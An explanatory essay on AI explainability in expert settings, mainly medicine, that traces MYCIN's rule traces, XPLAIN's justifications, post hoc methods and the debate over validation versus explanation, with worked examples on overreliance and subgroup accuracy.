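# Can human experts judge an AI system's explanations of its decisions?

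## What does it mean for an expert AI system to explain a decision?

An expert AI system makes judgements that people normally rely on trained specialists to make, such as which drug to prescribe, whether to grant a loan, or whether a mathematical proof holds. In many settings, a human expert, the reviewer, sees the system's decision, often with an explanation, and may accept or reject it. An explanation is whatever the system supplies beyond the decision itself to show how or why it reached that decision. These explanations have changed a good deal over fifty years because the techniques inside the systems have changed.

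### MYCIN and the replayed rule

MYCIN was a program that a group at Stanford University built in the 1970s to advise physicians on serious infections: which bacteria were the likely cause, and which antibiotics to give. Its medical knowledge consisted of if-then rules that the group had drawn from specialists, approximately 500 of them by the count in *Enhancing Academic Advisement with Case-Based Reasoning* (2026). Programs of this design went by the name "expert systems". ("Expert AI system" is meant more widely here, and covers any technique.)

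MYCIN worked backwards from a goal. To identify an organism, it looked up the rules whose conclusions bore on the organism's identity and tried to establish the conditions of each. A condition that was still open became a goal in its own right, which the program pursued through further rules or by putting a question to the physician. Here is an invented rule in the same style:

> Rule 12. If the infection is in the blood, and the patient has had a urinary catheter for more than three days, then there is suggestive evidence (0.6) that the organism is *E. coli*.

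The number is a certainty factor, a measure of how strongly to believe the conclusion if the conditions definitely hold. Suppose the program has already concluded that the infection is in the blood, and now displays a question about how long the patient has had a catheter. The physician can't see the relevance and types WHY. The program prints that the answer will help determine the organism's identity, and that the infection is already known to be in the blood, so by Rule 12 more than three days with a catheter would be evidence for *E. coli*. A second WHY moves up a level, and the program prints that it uses the identity to choose a drug. Typing HOW moves down a level, to the basis for an earlier conclusion. If the physician asks how the program established that the infection is in the blood, it prints the rule responsible. If the physician supplied that fact earlier, the program prints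 "You said so", as MYCIN did in a real session.

That session comes from *Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977), which describes how MYCIN produced its explanations. During a consultation MYCIN built a "history tree", a record of every goal, the rules it tried for that goal, and whether each rule succeeded or why it failed. To answer WHY, MYCIN moved up the tree, and to answer HOW, it moved down. It used templates to turn the rules into English, which was feasible because the rule language had only 60 basic components. The explanation could hardly misreport the reasoning, because it was a printout of that reasoning.

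*Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, the MYCIN project's own retrospective, traces the explanation facility to a debugging command that Edward Shortliffe, the program's original developer, used to display the current rule in programming code. The group noticed that an English version would help justify the program's questions to a doctor. Around the same time, in 1973, a researcher named Gorry argued from experience with a kidney-disease program at MIT that such programs must give reasons in terms a physician understands, so that the physician can correct a faulty step. Randall Davis then turned the debugging command into the WHY command and added HOW. Nearly ten years later, the project surveyed 200 physicians, who rated good explanations as the most important requirement for an acceptable consultation program.

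MYCIN gave good advice, but physicians never used it routinely. In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) had eight outside specialists rate prescriptions for ten difficult meningitis cases, without telling them who had written each prescription or that one of the prescribers was a computer. The specialists rated 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, against 42.5% to 62.5% for five members of Stanford's infectious-disease faculty. The test was small but fair. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a long review of the field, cites several researchers who attribute the failure of early expert systems to users not understanding the systems' reasoning. It would be a stretch to blame the explanations alone, because the review also mentions that clinics had no terminals and that someone had to type in all the patient data by hand, and *Causability and explainability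 of artificial intelligence in medicine* suggests the effort of maintaining the rules as another possible cause.

### What the rules left out

MYCIN's explanations could leave out why a rule was correct, though. William Clancey, who joined the project in 1975, noticed this with one of its simplest rules, which was not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to patients under eight. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) recalled knowing what every word of the rule meant and still not understanding why it was correct. The rule exists because tetracycline binds into growing bone and permanently discolours a child's teeth. MYCIN didn't need that information to give the right advice, so no one had put it in the program, and users couldn't get it by asking WHY, however many times they asked.

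After an attempt to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules went worse than expected, Clancey (1983), in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, identified further gaps in the program's explanations. A user who typed WHY could learn only which rule needed a fact and what that rule concluded. The user could not ask why the rule was true, or why MYCIN was considering one disease before another. Often the diseases came in that order only because of when people had entered the rules, since MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in numerical order and the numbers reflected the order of entry. A doctor who took the sequence of questions for a diagnostic strategy would have been mistaken.

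Clancey found that physicians, too, very often couldn't justify rules they believed and followed, or gave reasons so slowly and tentatively that they were plainly not recalling conscious steps. Experts skip the intermediate steps because these rarely change from one patient to the next, but a reviewer is needed partly for the patients in whom they do. A doctor who knows that young children aren't given tetracycline because it discolors their teeth can weigh that harm against an infection that no other available drug will treat. Without knowing the reason, the doctor can only follow the rule or ignore it.

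William Swartout met the same problem in a program that set doses of digitalis, a heart drug whose helpful dose is close to its poisonous one. When the program requested the patient's blood calcium and the user typed "why?", it replied that its top goal was to begin therapy, that one step was to check sensitivities, and that it was now checking the sensitivity due to calcium. Other explanations described only bookkeeping, such as setting a "factor of reduction" to 0.75. In *XPLAIN*, Swartout (1983) distinguished describing what a program does from justifying it, and compared the program to a cook who follows a recipe and bakes a good cake without knowing what the baking powder is for. The programmer had known why calcium mattered and used that knowledge to write the code, but the code did not record it.

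Swartout's remedy, XPLAIN, was a second program that wrote the dosing program and recorded its own decisions. It drew on a store of causal facts and a store of general methods. According to the causal facts, raised calcium and digitalis both make other parts of the heart more likely to take over its pace-setting, which can result in ventricular fibrillation, a dangerous disorder of the heartbeat. One general method was to check for any finding in the patient that adds to a dangerous effect of the drug, and to lower the dose if it is present. XPLAIN matched this method against the facts, found that high calcium and low potassium both fitted, wrote a check for each into the dosing program and stored the match. When a user asked "why?" about calcium, it could then retrieve the goal (anticipating digitalis poisoning), the causal link and the resulting reduction in dose. Swartout (1981), in *Explaining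 and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, adds that labels on the steps let the explanation routines leave out the bookkeeping.

This gave physicians reasons they could check against physiology, and the code had actually been generated from those reasons. But people had to write down the causal facts as well as the methods, and a mistaken fact would produce a mistaken dose with a fluent justification. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* recounts that Swartout and a colleague, Johanna Moore, later called the older approach the "recap as explanation" myth.

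### Systems with no rules to replay

*Medical Heuristic Learning* (2026) notes that hand-written rules were laborious to produce and adapted poorly to large, changing bodies of clinical data. The systems that replaced them learn from examples. Training adjusts numerical parameters, often millions of them, until the outputs fit the data, and no specialist states a rule. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) distinguishes two things that experts cannot tell by inspecting such a system: how the training data led to its parameters, and why a particular input leads to a particular output. A printout of the whole computation would be accurate, but nobody could read it.

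Some learned models are readable, such as short decision trees and compact lists of learned rules. According to *Medical Heuristic Learning*, such lists can remain competitive with opaque models. Amann, Vetter and colleagues (2022), in *To explain or not to explain?*, point out that models stay readable only while they are small and their inputs are few and simple enough. More often, developers leave the model opaque and afterwards apply a separate method to estimate what drove its output, which is called a "post hoc" explanation. Gambetti, Han and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, reviewed 31 studies of explanations in clinical decision support and found that more than 80% used post hoc methods.

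The main kinds of explanation in use are easiest to compare on a single case. Suppose a system advises admitting a patient with pneumonia to hospital (all the examples are invented).

| Kind of explanation | What the reviewer might see |
|---|---|
| Rule trace | "Rule 14 applied: age over 65 and breathing rate above 30, therefore admit." |
| Feature importance | "Breathing rate weighed most in this advice, followed by age." |
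| Similar past cases | "Of the five most similar earlier patients, four needed intensive care." |
| Counterfactual | "Had the breathing rate been 22 instead of 32, the advice would have been home treatment." |
| Rationale | "Admission is safer, because fast breathing at this age suggests the lungs are failing to keep up." |
| Chain of thought | "The patient is 71. A breathing rate of 32 is high. Blood pressure is normal. Two risk factors are present, so admit." |

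Feature importance for an image is usually shown as a saliency map, a coloured overlay on the regions that most influenced the output. For a table of patient data, a common method is SHAP, which divides the difference between this patient's prediction and the average prediction among the inputs. If the average risk of death is 10% and this patient's is 34%, SHAP might assign 14 of the 24 extra percentage points to breathing rate, 8 to age and 2 to everything else. The reviewer can see which inputs mattered and by how much, but gets no medical reason why they should. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, whom Hatherley and colleagues quote, objects that saliency maps explain nothing "except where the network is looking". Counterfactuals resemble the way people explain things to each other, by contrasting what happened with what might have happened, though Amann and colleagues warn that useful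 ones can be hard to find and take a lot of computation.

The last two rows of the table apply mainly to language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. A rationale gives reasons for a decision in ordinary language, and the model may write it after making the decision. A chain of thought is the step-by-step reasoning that the model writes before or with its answer. Both can include the medical knowledge behind the advice, which MYCIN's explanations lacked, but unlike MYCIN's explanations, they aren't guaranteed to match how the system reached its decision. Swartout had seen a similar problem in programs that displayed explanations written in advance by a programmer. Anyone could change the code without changing the text, and then the two no longer agreed. A language model's rationale can sound like XPLAIN's justification, but no comparable record ties it to the computation that produced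 the decision. A chain of thought is more likely to reflect that computation, since the answer can depend on the steps written before it, but researchers have to measure how much it does.

### Accepting and rejecting

Whatever the reviewer sees, the review ends in one of four ways.

| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is right** | Right decision stands | Underreliance |
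| **AI is wrong** | Overreliance | Error caught |

Overreliance is accepting the system's decision when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting it when it is right. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, is a possible cause of overreliance. Overreliance can also occur without automation bias, because a reviewer can study a wrong answer carefully and still accept it.

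It can be hard to tell underreliance on an AI system from justified dismissal of its advice. Amann and colleagues describe a system that listens to calls to an emergency line in Copenhagen and alerts the dispatcher when it detects a cardiac arrest. On past recordings, the system alone recognised more arrests than the dispatchers had, and faster. In a randomised trial, however, dispatchers who received the alerts did not do significantly better than those who didn't, and they rarely acted adequately on them. That looks like underreliance, but the system also raised many false alarms, which a dispatcher is right to dismiss. Because the alerts didn't indicate what had triggered them, dispatchers had little basis for telling false alarms from real arrests.

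The hope behind most arrangements of this sort is complementary performance: human and AI together doing better than either does alone. The arithmetic is less friendly than it sounds. Take a yes-or-no decision on which the system is right in 90 cases out of 100 and the reviewer, working alone, in 80. Suppose the reviewer catches 5 of the system's 10 errors but also rejects 9 of its 90 right answers. Together they get 81 + 5 = 86 right, which beats the reviewer and falls short of the system. In general, if the system is right with probability *p*, and the reviewer accepts a share *a* of its right answers and rejects a share *r* of its wrong ones, the pair are right with probability *pa* + (1 − *p*)*r*. This exceeds *p* only when

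(1 − *p*)*r* > *p*(1 − *a*),

that is, when the errors caught outnumber the right answers thrown away. For a system that is right 99 times in 100, a reviewer who wrongly rejects even one answer per hundred has already used up the whole possible gain. And where there are more than two possible answers, rejecting the wrong one is only half the job, since the reviewer still has to find the right one.

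An explanation is useful if it reduces the number of cases in which the expert accepts a wrong decision from the system or rejects a correct one. Experiments are needed to show whether explanations do this for real professionals.

### Three separate questions

People who ask for an explanation tend to want answers to three separate questions: whether the decision is right, whether the explanation accurately describes what the system did, and whether the reviewer can find out if the decision is right before having to act.

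The tetracycline rule shows how the first two differ. MYCIN's trace was faithful, meaning that it correctly described how the system reached its decision. If someone had entered the rule with the wrong age, the trace would still have been faithful, but the advice would have been wrong. Conversely, a system might recommend the right treatment because of a quirk in its training data, such as the model of scanner a particular hospital uses, and then give a textbook reason that played no part in the decision. That reason would misdescribe how the system decided, but it would be medically sound, and a physician could use it to confirm the treatment. An explanation can also be merely plausible, meaning that it convinces the reader whether or not it is faithful or the decision is right.

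The third question is how much work and time it takes to check an explanation. An explanation is checkable if it lets the reviewer establish whether the decision is right with less work than deciding from scratch. The checking time is how long this takes. How much time a reviewer has depends on the job. A mathematician may have months, but the Copenhagen dispatcher has a caller on the line and a patient whose heart has stopped. Every minute without chest compressions lowers the chance of resuscitation, and after fifteen minutes survival is unlikely. An explanation that took five minutes to check would be useless there, however good it was.

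## Why ask for an explanation if the system has a good record?

A reviewer could save the time it takes to check explanations by accepting the advice of a system that is nearly always right. Several philosophers and physicians have argued that a good test record is a better reason to trust a system than an explanation is. Whether they are right depends partly on what people want the explanation for.

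### What people use explanations for

An explanation can help an expert catch an error in the case at hand that the system's test record would not reveal. Suppose a physician reads that a system advised sending a patient home because the patient's temperature is normal. The physician may know that the patient took paracetamol an hour ago, which could have lowered a fever.

People affected by a decision want an explanation they can contest. A loan applicant who learns that the system counted an unpaid debt may be able to show that the debt belongs to someone else with the same name, and some laws now entitle people to this kind of information. Doctors have a different concern, because they are responsible for what happens to the patient. In *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?*, Abgrall, Holder and colleagues (2024) ask how anyone can take responsibility for a decision based on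 a model they don't fully understand.

People can also learn from explanations. Abgrall and colleagues describe warning systems for sepsis and kidney injury that display the factors behind each patient's warning, so that staff can address the ones they can change. But a factor that predicts an illness doesn't necessarily cause it, and Amann and colleagues warn that clinicians may infer a cause from an explanation that shows only a correlation.

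Finally, explanations can help people foresee where a system will fail. Abgrall and colleagues give two examples. A model for predicting deaths in intensive care treated a priest's visit as a strong sign that the patient would soon die. This pattern held in the hospital records the model learned from, but its predictions would go wrong if visiting habits changed. Some systems for detecting Covid pneumonia on chest X-rays relied on features such as the letter "R" that marks the patient's right side. Researchers found both faults by studying the models outside patient care.

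### What physicians said they wanted

The physicians whom the MYCIN project surveyed put explanation first. Teach and Shortliffe (1981), in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, had answers from 146 of them, fewer than the 200 in the project's later retrospective. Of these, 85 had signed up for a Stanford course on medical computing. The other 61 were Stanford faculty and local doctors, out of 149 who received the questionnaire. They rated fifteen demands that one might make of an advice program, on a scale from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important). These are seven of the fifteen:

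| The program should... | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| explain its diagnostic and treatment decisions to physicians | 1.42 |
| be portable and available at any time and place | 1.14 |
| display an understanding of its own medical knowledge | 0.99 |
| simulate physicians' thought processes | 0.64 |
| never make an error in planning treatment | −0.25 |
| never make an incorrect diagnosis | −0.45 |
| become the standard for acceptable medical practice | −0.80 |

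The doctors would accept a program that made mistakes, but they wanted to know the reasons for its advice. They may have meant to catch the mistakes themselves, but the questionnaire didn't ask why they wanted explanations. Teach and Shortliffe concluded that a system should justify its advice in terms that are "understandable and persuasive", but a persuasive justification will lead doctors to accept wrong advice as well as right advice. The sample was local and partly self-selected, and nearly half of the doctors had no experience with computers, so many were rating something they had to imagine.

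The doctors also didn't have to say how much accuracy they would give up for an explanation. A later study, which Abgrall and colleagues cite, compared how much members of the public valued each. For medical decisions such as diagnosing a stroke, people put accuracy first. They cared more about explanations in areas such as criminal justice, where they wanted to know that the decision was fair.

### The case for going by the record

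Medical practice has never required doctors to know how a treatment works. They prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone found out how it relieves pain, and nobody is yet sure how lithium steadies mood. Doctors accepted both drugs because trials showed that they help.

Theories about why a treatment should work have sometimes done harm. For much of the twentieth century, surgeons treated breast cancer by removing the whole breast and the chest muscles beneath it, on the theory that removing more tissue made the cancer less likely to return. Any of those surgeons could have given a patient a clear and sensible explanation for the operation, but it would have been mistaken. Trials eventually showed that patients lived just as long after smaller operations.

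Those who argue from such cases want hospitals to treat an AI system like a drug. They want it tested on the exact task it will perform, with patients like those it will be used on, and compared with the alternatives. If an opaque system makes fewer mistakes than a readable one, they argue, a hospital that prefers the readable one is accepting avoidable harm to patients. Many opaque systems are already in use. According to *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, a 2021 article, they make up a substantial proportion of the AI-based devices that the US Food and Drug Administration has allowed onto the market.

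In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) give the position a philosophical basis. They hold that people are justified in believing a result if it comes from a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time, even if nobody can see inside it. For example, staff are justified in believing that a chemotherapy dose calculated by a system is right if they have good grounds for thinking the system reliable. The grounds can be tests against known answers and experimental data, checks that the results aren't an artefact of how developers built the model, a history of successful use, and the judgement of experts.

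Durán and Jongsma also argue that explanations can't replace such grounds. A doctor who relies on a post hoc explanation needs some reason to think that the separate program that produced it is accurate, and the explanation itself can't provide one. This is a good argument against treating an explanation as proof of how the system works, but it has less force when the doctor can compare the explanation with the patient. If the explanation mentions low potassium, the doctor can check the laboratory report, whichever program produced the explanation.

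Durán and Jongsma don't tell doctors to always act on a reliable system's output. Suppose a system correctly detects that a premature baby has a raised risk of a dangerous infection. One doctor gives antibiotics immediately, while another waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both believe the prediction and are putting safety first.

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, reach a similar conclusion from the weaknesses of existing methods. They argue that these methods can't justify a decision about an individual patient and that thorough validation is a more direct way to make systems safe. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, summarise the reason: users often can't tell whether the explanation of a single case makes sense, so they fall back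 on intuition. If a saliency map highlights a kidney, for example, the doctor can't know whether the system responded to the kidney or to something else in the same region.

Cinà and colleagues accept this for images but not for patient records, where an input such as blood glucose has a clear meaning and a doctor can consider whether it should matter. In a talk covered in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, Ghassemi still recommended using explanations to audit and monitor systems, which is how researchers found the priest and the letter "R".

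### What an average leaves out

A system's record covers many cases, but a doctor using it has to decide about a particular patient. McCradden (*When is accuracy off-target?*, 2021) points out that patients differ in ways no algorithm fully captures and that medical knowledge keeps changing. Even the best system will therefore sometimes be wrong, and doctors need to be able to recognise and reject its mistakes.

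Suppose a system sorts pneumonia patients into those who can go home and those who need a hospital bed. It is right in 95% of cases overall. But 5% of the patients have asthma, and for them it is right only 60% of the time. For 1,000 patients, the numbers are as follows:

| | Patients | Right | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With asthma | 50 | 30 | 20 | 60% |
| Without asthma | 950 | 920 | 30 | 96.8% |
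| All | 1,000 | 950 | 50 | 95% |

Patients with asthma make up 5% of the total but account for 40% of the errors. The system is also wrong for 40% of these patients, almost thirteen times its error rate for the others. Nobody could guess this from the overall accuracy of 95%. If the system did as well on asthma patients as on everyone else, that figure would rise only to 96.8%, and a hospital would hardly take such a small difference as a warning.

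Testing can uncover the problem if the testers record who has asthma and think to analyze those patients separately. A trial with 400 patients would include about 20 with asthma. If the system got 12 of them right, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy in patients with asthma would run from about 39% to 78%. That estimate is imprecise, but low enough to cause concern. For a condition that affects one patient in 200, the same trial would include about two people with the condition, which is too few to draw a conclusion.

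Whether an explanation would reveal the problem depends on why the system fails. In a well-known case, a neural network trained on the records of pneumonia patients learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. Patients with asthma had died less often in those records because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. If the system in the example had learned the same pattern, its explanation would list asthma as a reason to send the patient home, and most doctors would object.

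But the system might fail because it has no field for asthma. Its explanation might then list the patient's age and normal blood pressure, which are accurate and sensible reasons, and the doctor would have to notice that asthma was missing. Or the system might read X-rays and misjudge how asthmatic lungs look. A saliency map would then highlight the lungs, as it does when the system is right.

Even when an explanation exposes a bad reason, the doctor learns about only one piece of advice. To find out that the system is right for only 60% of patients with asthma, someone has to collect cases and count. Doctors can then use that figure without any explanation. Suppose a doctor working alone is right 80% of the time, including for patients with asthma. If the doctor decides the 50 asthma cases alone and accepts the system's advice on the rest, the number of right decisions rises from 950 to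 920 + 40 = 960. The explanation could still be valuable for prompting the hospital to look at asthma in the first place.

Overall accuracy is even less informative when the condition is rare. Amann and colleagues report that fewer than 1% of emergency calls in Copenhagen concern a cardiac arrest, so a system that never raised an alert would be right about more than 99% of calls.

A system's record also depends on what counts as a right answer. McCradden discusses a simulated system that recommended antidepressants according to the risk that the patient would stop taking them. Patients also care about side effects and cost. A doctor who prescribes a different drug because the patient can't afford the recommended one hasn't made a mistake, though a test based only on dropout risk might count it as one.

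### Records go out of date

*We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues, 2021) replies to Durán and Jongsma that a system can be reliable at one place and time but not another. The paper imagines a system that assesses how severe a patient's cancer is. Some patients live near a toxic factory, and when their scans are doubtful, the system rightly diagnoses severe cancer. Five years later the factory closes and the extra risk disappears, but the system keeps diagnosing severe cancer in that postcode. Surgeons remove tumours that would never have caused trouble, and it is hard to tell afterwards that the operations were unnecessary.

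Véliz and colleagues say that only randomised trials would reveal this, so the example is partly an argument for more testing. But trials take years. If an explanation listed the postcode among the reasons for a diagnosis, a local doctor who knew about the factory could raise the question the same day.

The comparison with drugs is weaker here as well. Véliz and colleagues note that aspirin works the same way every year, while many AI systems change as they take in new data. Cinà and colleagues add that hospitals let only specialists operate X-ray machines, because complex equipment can fail in ways that its users need to control. They see no need to choose between testing a system and explaining it. Trials are slow and expensive, and developers who find that a model relies on something clinically implausible can discard it before a trial starts.

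### Do people explain themselves any better?

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, suspect that people hold machines to a standard that no human expert meets. A loan officer can give reasons for turning an applicant down, but may have reacted to the applicant's unshaven face without knowing it. A judge may settle on a fair outcome first and look for precedents afterwards. We accept the reasons they state and don't ask what went on in their brains. Zerilli and colleagues support a right to an explanation, but they think a machine should give the same everyday kind of reasons that people give. Requiring a full account of how it works could keep more accurate systems out of the fields that need them most.

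Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues think we demand less of human decision-makers than of AI systems because we wrongly believe that we understand how people decide (reported in Young 2022).

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, grants that people are opaque but denies that machines therefore deserve the same treatment. Hill argues that people's hidden thought processes are much alike and have changed little over a long time, so we know roughly what to expect from them. AI systems learn from different data, serve different goals and develop quickly. Hill's most dramatic example is an AI that decides to turn the universe into paper clips, but the X-ray systems support the same point. They used a letter at the edge of the picture to diagnose pneumonia, which no radiologist would do, though a tired one may miss a shadow on a lung.

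Hill adds that plausible reasons can disguise a process that would alarm us if we saw it, which is a problem for the proposal to settle for everyday reasons. Colleagues can often guess what lies behind a doctor's stated reasons because they have made similar decisions themselves, but they have no such experience to draw on with a machine.

### Answering for the decision

Someone has to answer for each decision, even when the system has a good record. Durán and Jongsma point out that physicians already take responsibility for MRI scans without being able to explain fully how the scanner works, and that they understand it well enough to be in control. This comparison is somewhat too favorable to AI systems. A scanner produces an image for a radiologist to interpret, but a system that reports "malignant, 93%" has also interpreted the image, which leaves the radiologist less to judge.

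McCradden argues that clinicians are accountable for helping the patient, which takes more than accuracy. But McCradden doesn't conclude that clinicians need explanations, and cites evidence that an explanation can make wrong advice more convincing. McCradden's suggested remedy is to make very clear which single goal a system serves, so that doctors don't mistake its output for a complete clinical judgement.

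Véliz and colleagues point out that a system that recommends chemotherapy may have a built-in value judgment about how much pain is worth enduring for a longer life, and neither the doctor nor the patient can tell. Developers could disclose that judgment once, for the whole system, without explaining any individual recommendation.

### Readable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that developers should stop using opaque models where the stakes are high and build models that people can read. Rudin thinks attempts to explain opaque models are likely to perpetuate bad practices and could do catastrophic harm. Someone reading a short scoring rule sees the actual basis of every decision, not another program's estimate of it. In the pneumonia example, the rule would either subtract points for asthma or not mention it, and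 a lung specialist could spot either fault before the hospital used the rule on patients.

Some evidence supports Rudin against the usual objection that readable models are less accurate, at least for data that come as a table of measurements. Durán and Jongsma wonder whether insisting on readable models would defeat the purpose of using AI, but Cinà and colleagues cite a stroke-prediction model that matched the most accurate methods and was as easy to read as the scores doctors already use. Abgrall and colleagues say the difference in performance is often minimal with structured medical data. In such cases it is hard to see why a hospital would choose the opaque model. Images are harder, because a single pixel means nothing to a reader.

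### The dispute in 2026

Researchers are still debating whether medical AI needs to be explainable at all. Blackman and Veerapen examined the question in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025). In 2026, Hatherley and colleagues defended post hoc explanations against the criticism that these only approximate what a system does. They argued that an approximation can still help clinicians understand how the system behaves and justify what they do with its advice.

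Language models make it harder to rely on either explanations or a good record. Abgrall and colleagues note that these models are extremely complex, that companies restrict access to their inner workings, and that there are no clear benchmarks for judging their explanations. A language model's record is also harder to establish. A hospital can test a sepsis alarm on the one task it performs. Because doctors can ask a language model almost anything and developers keep replacing the models, the record may come from different questions and an older version.

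## What makes an explanation of a machine decision good?

Three days after an abdominal operation, a patient develops a fever and a cough. The chest X-ray shows a pale patch at the bottom of the right lung. An AI system classifies the image as pneumonia, with a probability of 87%, and the radiologist has to accept or reject that diagnosis. Pneumonia is an infection that usually needs antibiotics. But part of a lung can also collapse after an operation, often because the patient has been breathing shallowly, and this looks pale on an X-ray too. Doctors treat a collapse with breathing exercises, and antibiotics do nothing for it.

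Suppose the system can supply four explanations (the case is invented):

- a heatmap (another name for a saliency map), with the lower right lung in red
- five similar X-rays from the hospital's archive, four from patients with confirmed pneumonia and one from a patient with a collapsed lung
- a counterfactual: "If the patch had been as dark as the rest of the lung, the reading would have been normal."
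- a rationale: "Pneumonia is more likely than a collapse. Air-filled airways are visible inside the patch, and the diaphragm is at its normal height, whereas a collapse would usually have pulled it up. The recent operation is a reason to suspect a collapse."

Philosophers, psychologists and the builders of expert systems have all proposed standards for comparing such explanations.

### Why this rather than that

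In *The Scientific Image* (1980), the philosopher Bas van Fraassen argued that a why-question usually implies an unstated contrast. Someone who asks why the system read the X-ray as pneumonia may want to know why it chose pneumonia rather than a collapsed lung, why it chose pneumonia rather than nothing at all, or why it found pneumonia today but not yesterday. Each question needs a different answer. *Explainable AI* (2017) gives the general form as "Why P rather than Q?", where P is the fact and Q, the foil, is what the person expected.

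Another philosopher, Peter Lipton, argued in 1990 that the answer has to include a cause of P that has no counterpart in the case of Q. His example was paresis, a form of paralysis that only people with untreated syphilis get, and that few of them do. If Jones has paresis and Smith doesn't, Jones's syphilis explains the difference if Smith never had syphilis, but not if he did.

The heatmap and the counterfactual both show that the system didn't call the X-ray normal because of the patch. But a collapse would also have produced a patch, so neither helps a radiologist who wants to know why the system ruled out a collapse. A different counterfactual would help: "If the right side of the diaphragm had been two centimetres higher, the reading would have been a collapse."

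Contrastive questions are also easier to answer, as Lipton pointed out, because the explainer needs to know only what differs between the two cases. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) cites the philosopher David-Hillel Ruben, who doubts that all causal explanations are contrastive and thinks that traditional theories can handle those that are. This dispute matters little to a reviewer who already has another diagnosis in mind, but in practice the system may be unable to identify that diagnosis.

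Swartout encountered such foils in the spring of 1979, when medical students and fellows tried the digitalis program and asked their questions aloud. One asked how the program calculated its target for the amount of drug in the body, and added, "That's a little lower than I anticipated." The foil was the user's own estimate, which the program did not have.

### A few causes, for a particular listener

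In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) surveyed more than 250 social science publications on explanation. Miller confirmed that people ask contrastive questions and found that they rarely want the complete cause of an event. A full account of why a patient has pneumonia would include the bacterium, the shallow breathing, the patient's age, the crowded ward and the fact that the patient has lungs. People pick one or two of these, and cognitive biases influence which ones.

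An AI system that reads X-rays may take in a million pixels, so any explanation short enough to read leaves out nearly everything. The explanation's designer chooses what to include, and a selection that makes the system's conclusion look sensible can omit the detail that would have shown it was wrong.

Miller also found that statistics make unsatisfying explanations unless a cause accompanies them. Telling a radiologist that "four out of five patches like this are pneumonia" doesn't explain why this patch would be pneumonia. A reviewer can still use the probability to decide how closely to check a reading, since one at 60% deserves a closer look than one at 99%.

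Finally, explanation is social, so a good explainer considers what the listener already knows. A first-year student may not know, as a radiologist does, that a collapse pulls the diaphragm up. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026), a paper on requirements for software that explains itself, includes this in its definition of understandability, which requires the information to help members of a particular target group.

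Miller focused mainly on everyday explanations, the kind people give each other about particular events. The findings describe what people expect and accept. They can't establish what a reviewer needs, because people may accept an explanation that doesn't help them spot a mistake.

### What the builders of expert systems asked for

In 1993 Swartout and Moore listed five requirements for explanations from expert systems:

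- fidelity: the explanation matches what the system does
- understandability: users can follow it
- sufficiency: the system holds enough knowledge to answer the questions users ask
- low cost to build: explanations don't add too much to the developers' work
- efficiency: producing explanations doesn't slow the system down

*Requirements for an expert system explanation facility* (Moore and Paris, 1991) gives an earlier list, based partly on studies of how people explain things. People who seek advice often don't understand the first explanation and ask follow-up questions, so a system should be able to answer these questions or try a different explanation. It should also take into account what the user knows and what it has already told them. For fidelity, Moore and Paris required the system to compose its explanations from the same knowledge it used to solve the problem.

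A present-day language model easily meets many of the criteria on this second list, but not fidelity. It writes naturally, answers follow-up questions and can rephrase an explanation for a beginner.

Whether users understand an explanation depends on its vocabulary as well as its style. In Swartout's trial, the program asked whether the patient's renal function was stable, and one user wasn't sure whether "stable" included kidneys that worked poorly but steadily, which it did. A user who guessed wrong would have entered a false fact, and every later explanation would have been based on it.

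Neither list asks for evidence against the system's decision. That idea has another source, the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument. According to *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, Gregor and Benbasat reviewed a large number of empirical studies in 1999 and recommended that explanations follow this model. It divides an argument into six parts:

| Part | In the X-ray case |
|---|---|
| Claim | The patient has pneumonia. |
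| Grounds | Airways are visible in the patch, and the diaphragm is at its normal height. |
| Warrant (why the grounds support the claim) | A collapse usually pulls the diaphragm up, and pneumonia usually doesn't. |
| Backing (support for the warrant) | Studies have compared X-rays with confirmed diagnoses. |
| Qualifier | Probably |
| Rebuttal | A small collapse can leave the diaphragm where it was. |

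MYCIN's explanation of the tetracycline rule had a claim, grounds and a warrant, but it lacked the backing, which was the fact about children's teeth. The rebuttal is particularly useful to a radiologist because it describes when the reading could be wrong even though every statement in the explanation is true.

### Explaining a decision and justifying it

Swartout distinguished describing what a program does from justifying it. Gates and Leake later called these two aims "transparency" and "justification" in *Evaluating CBR Explanation Capabilities*, a survey of systems that reason from past cases.

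Suppose the X-ray system has learned that images from portable machines often show pneumonia, because hospitals use those machines for patients too ill to leave their beds. The engineers who maintain the system need to know this, and so does the hospital, which will want to check how the system performs on patients who can walk. The radiologist deciding about antibiotics needs a justification, such as the one about the diaphragm.

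Readers can easily mistake transparency for justification. CHAI's *Causality in Explainable AI* gives the example of a system that flags a patient as at risk of sepsis and lists low blood pressure as the leading factor. The patient may have taken a drug that lowers blood pressure, or may always have had low readings, but a clinician will be tempted to conclude that sepsis is lowering the blood pressure, which would be urgent.

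A system can usually justify a wrong answer with true statements. If it had interpreted the same X-ray as showing a collapse, it could have cited the recent operation and the position of the patch. The radiologist can't tell how strong the case is without also seeing the evidence against it.

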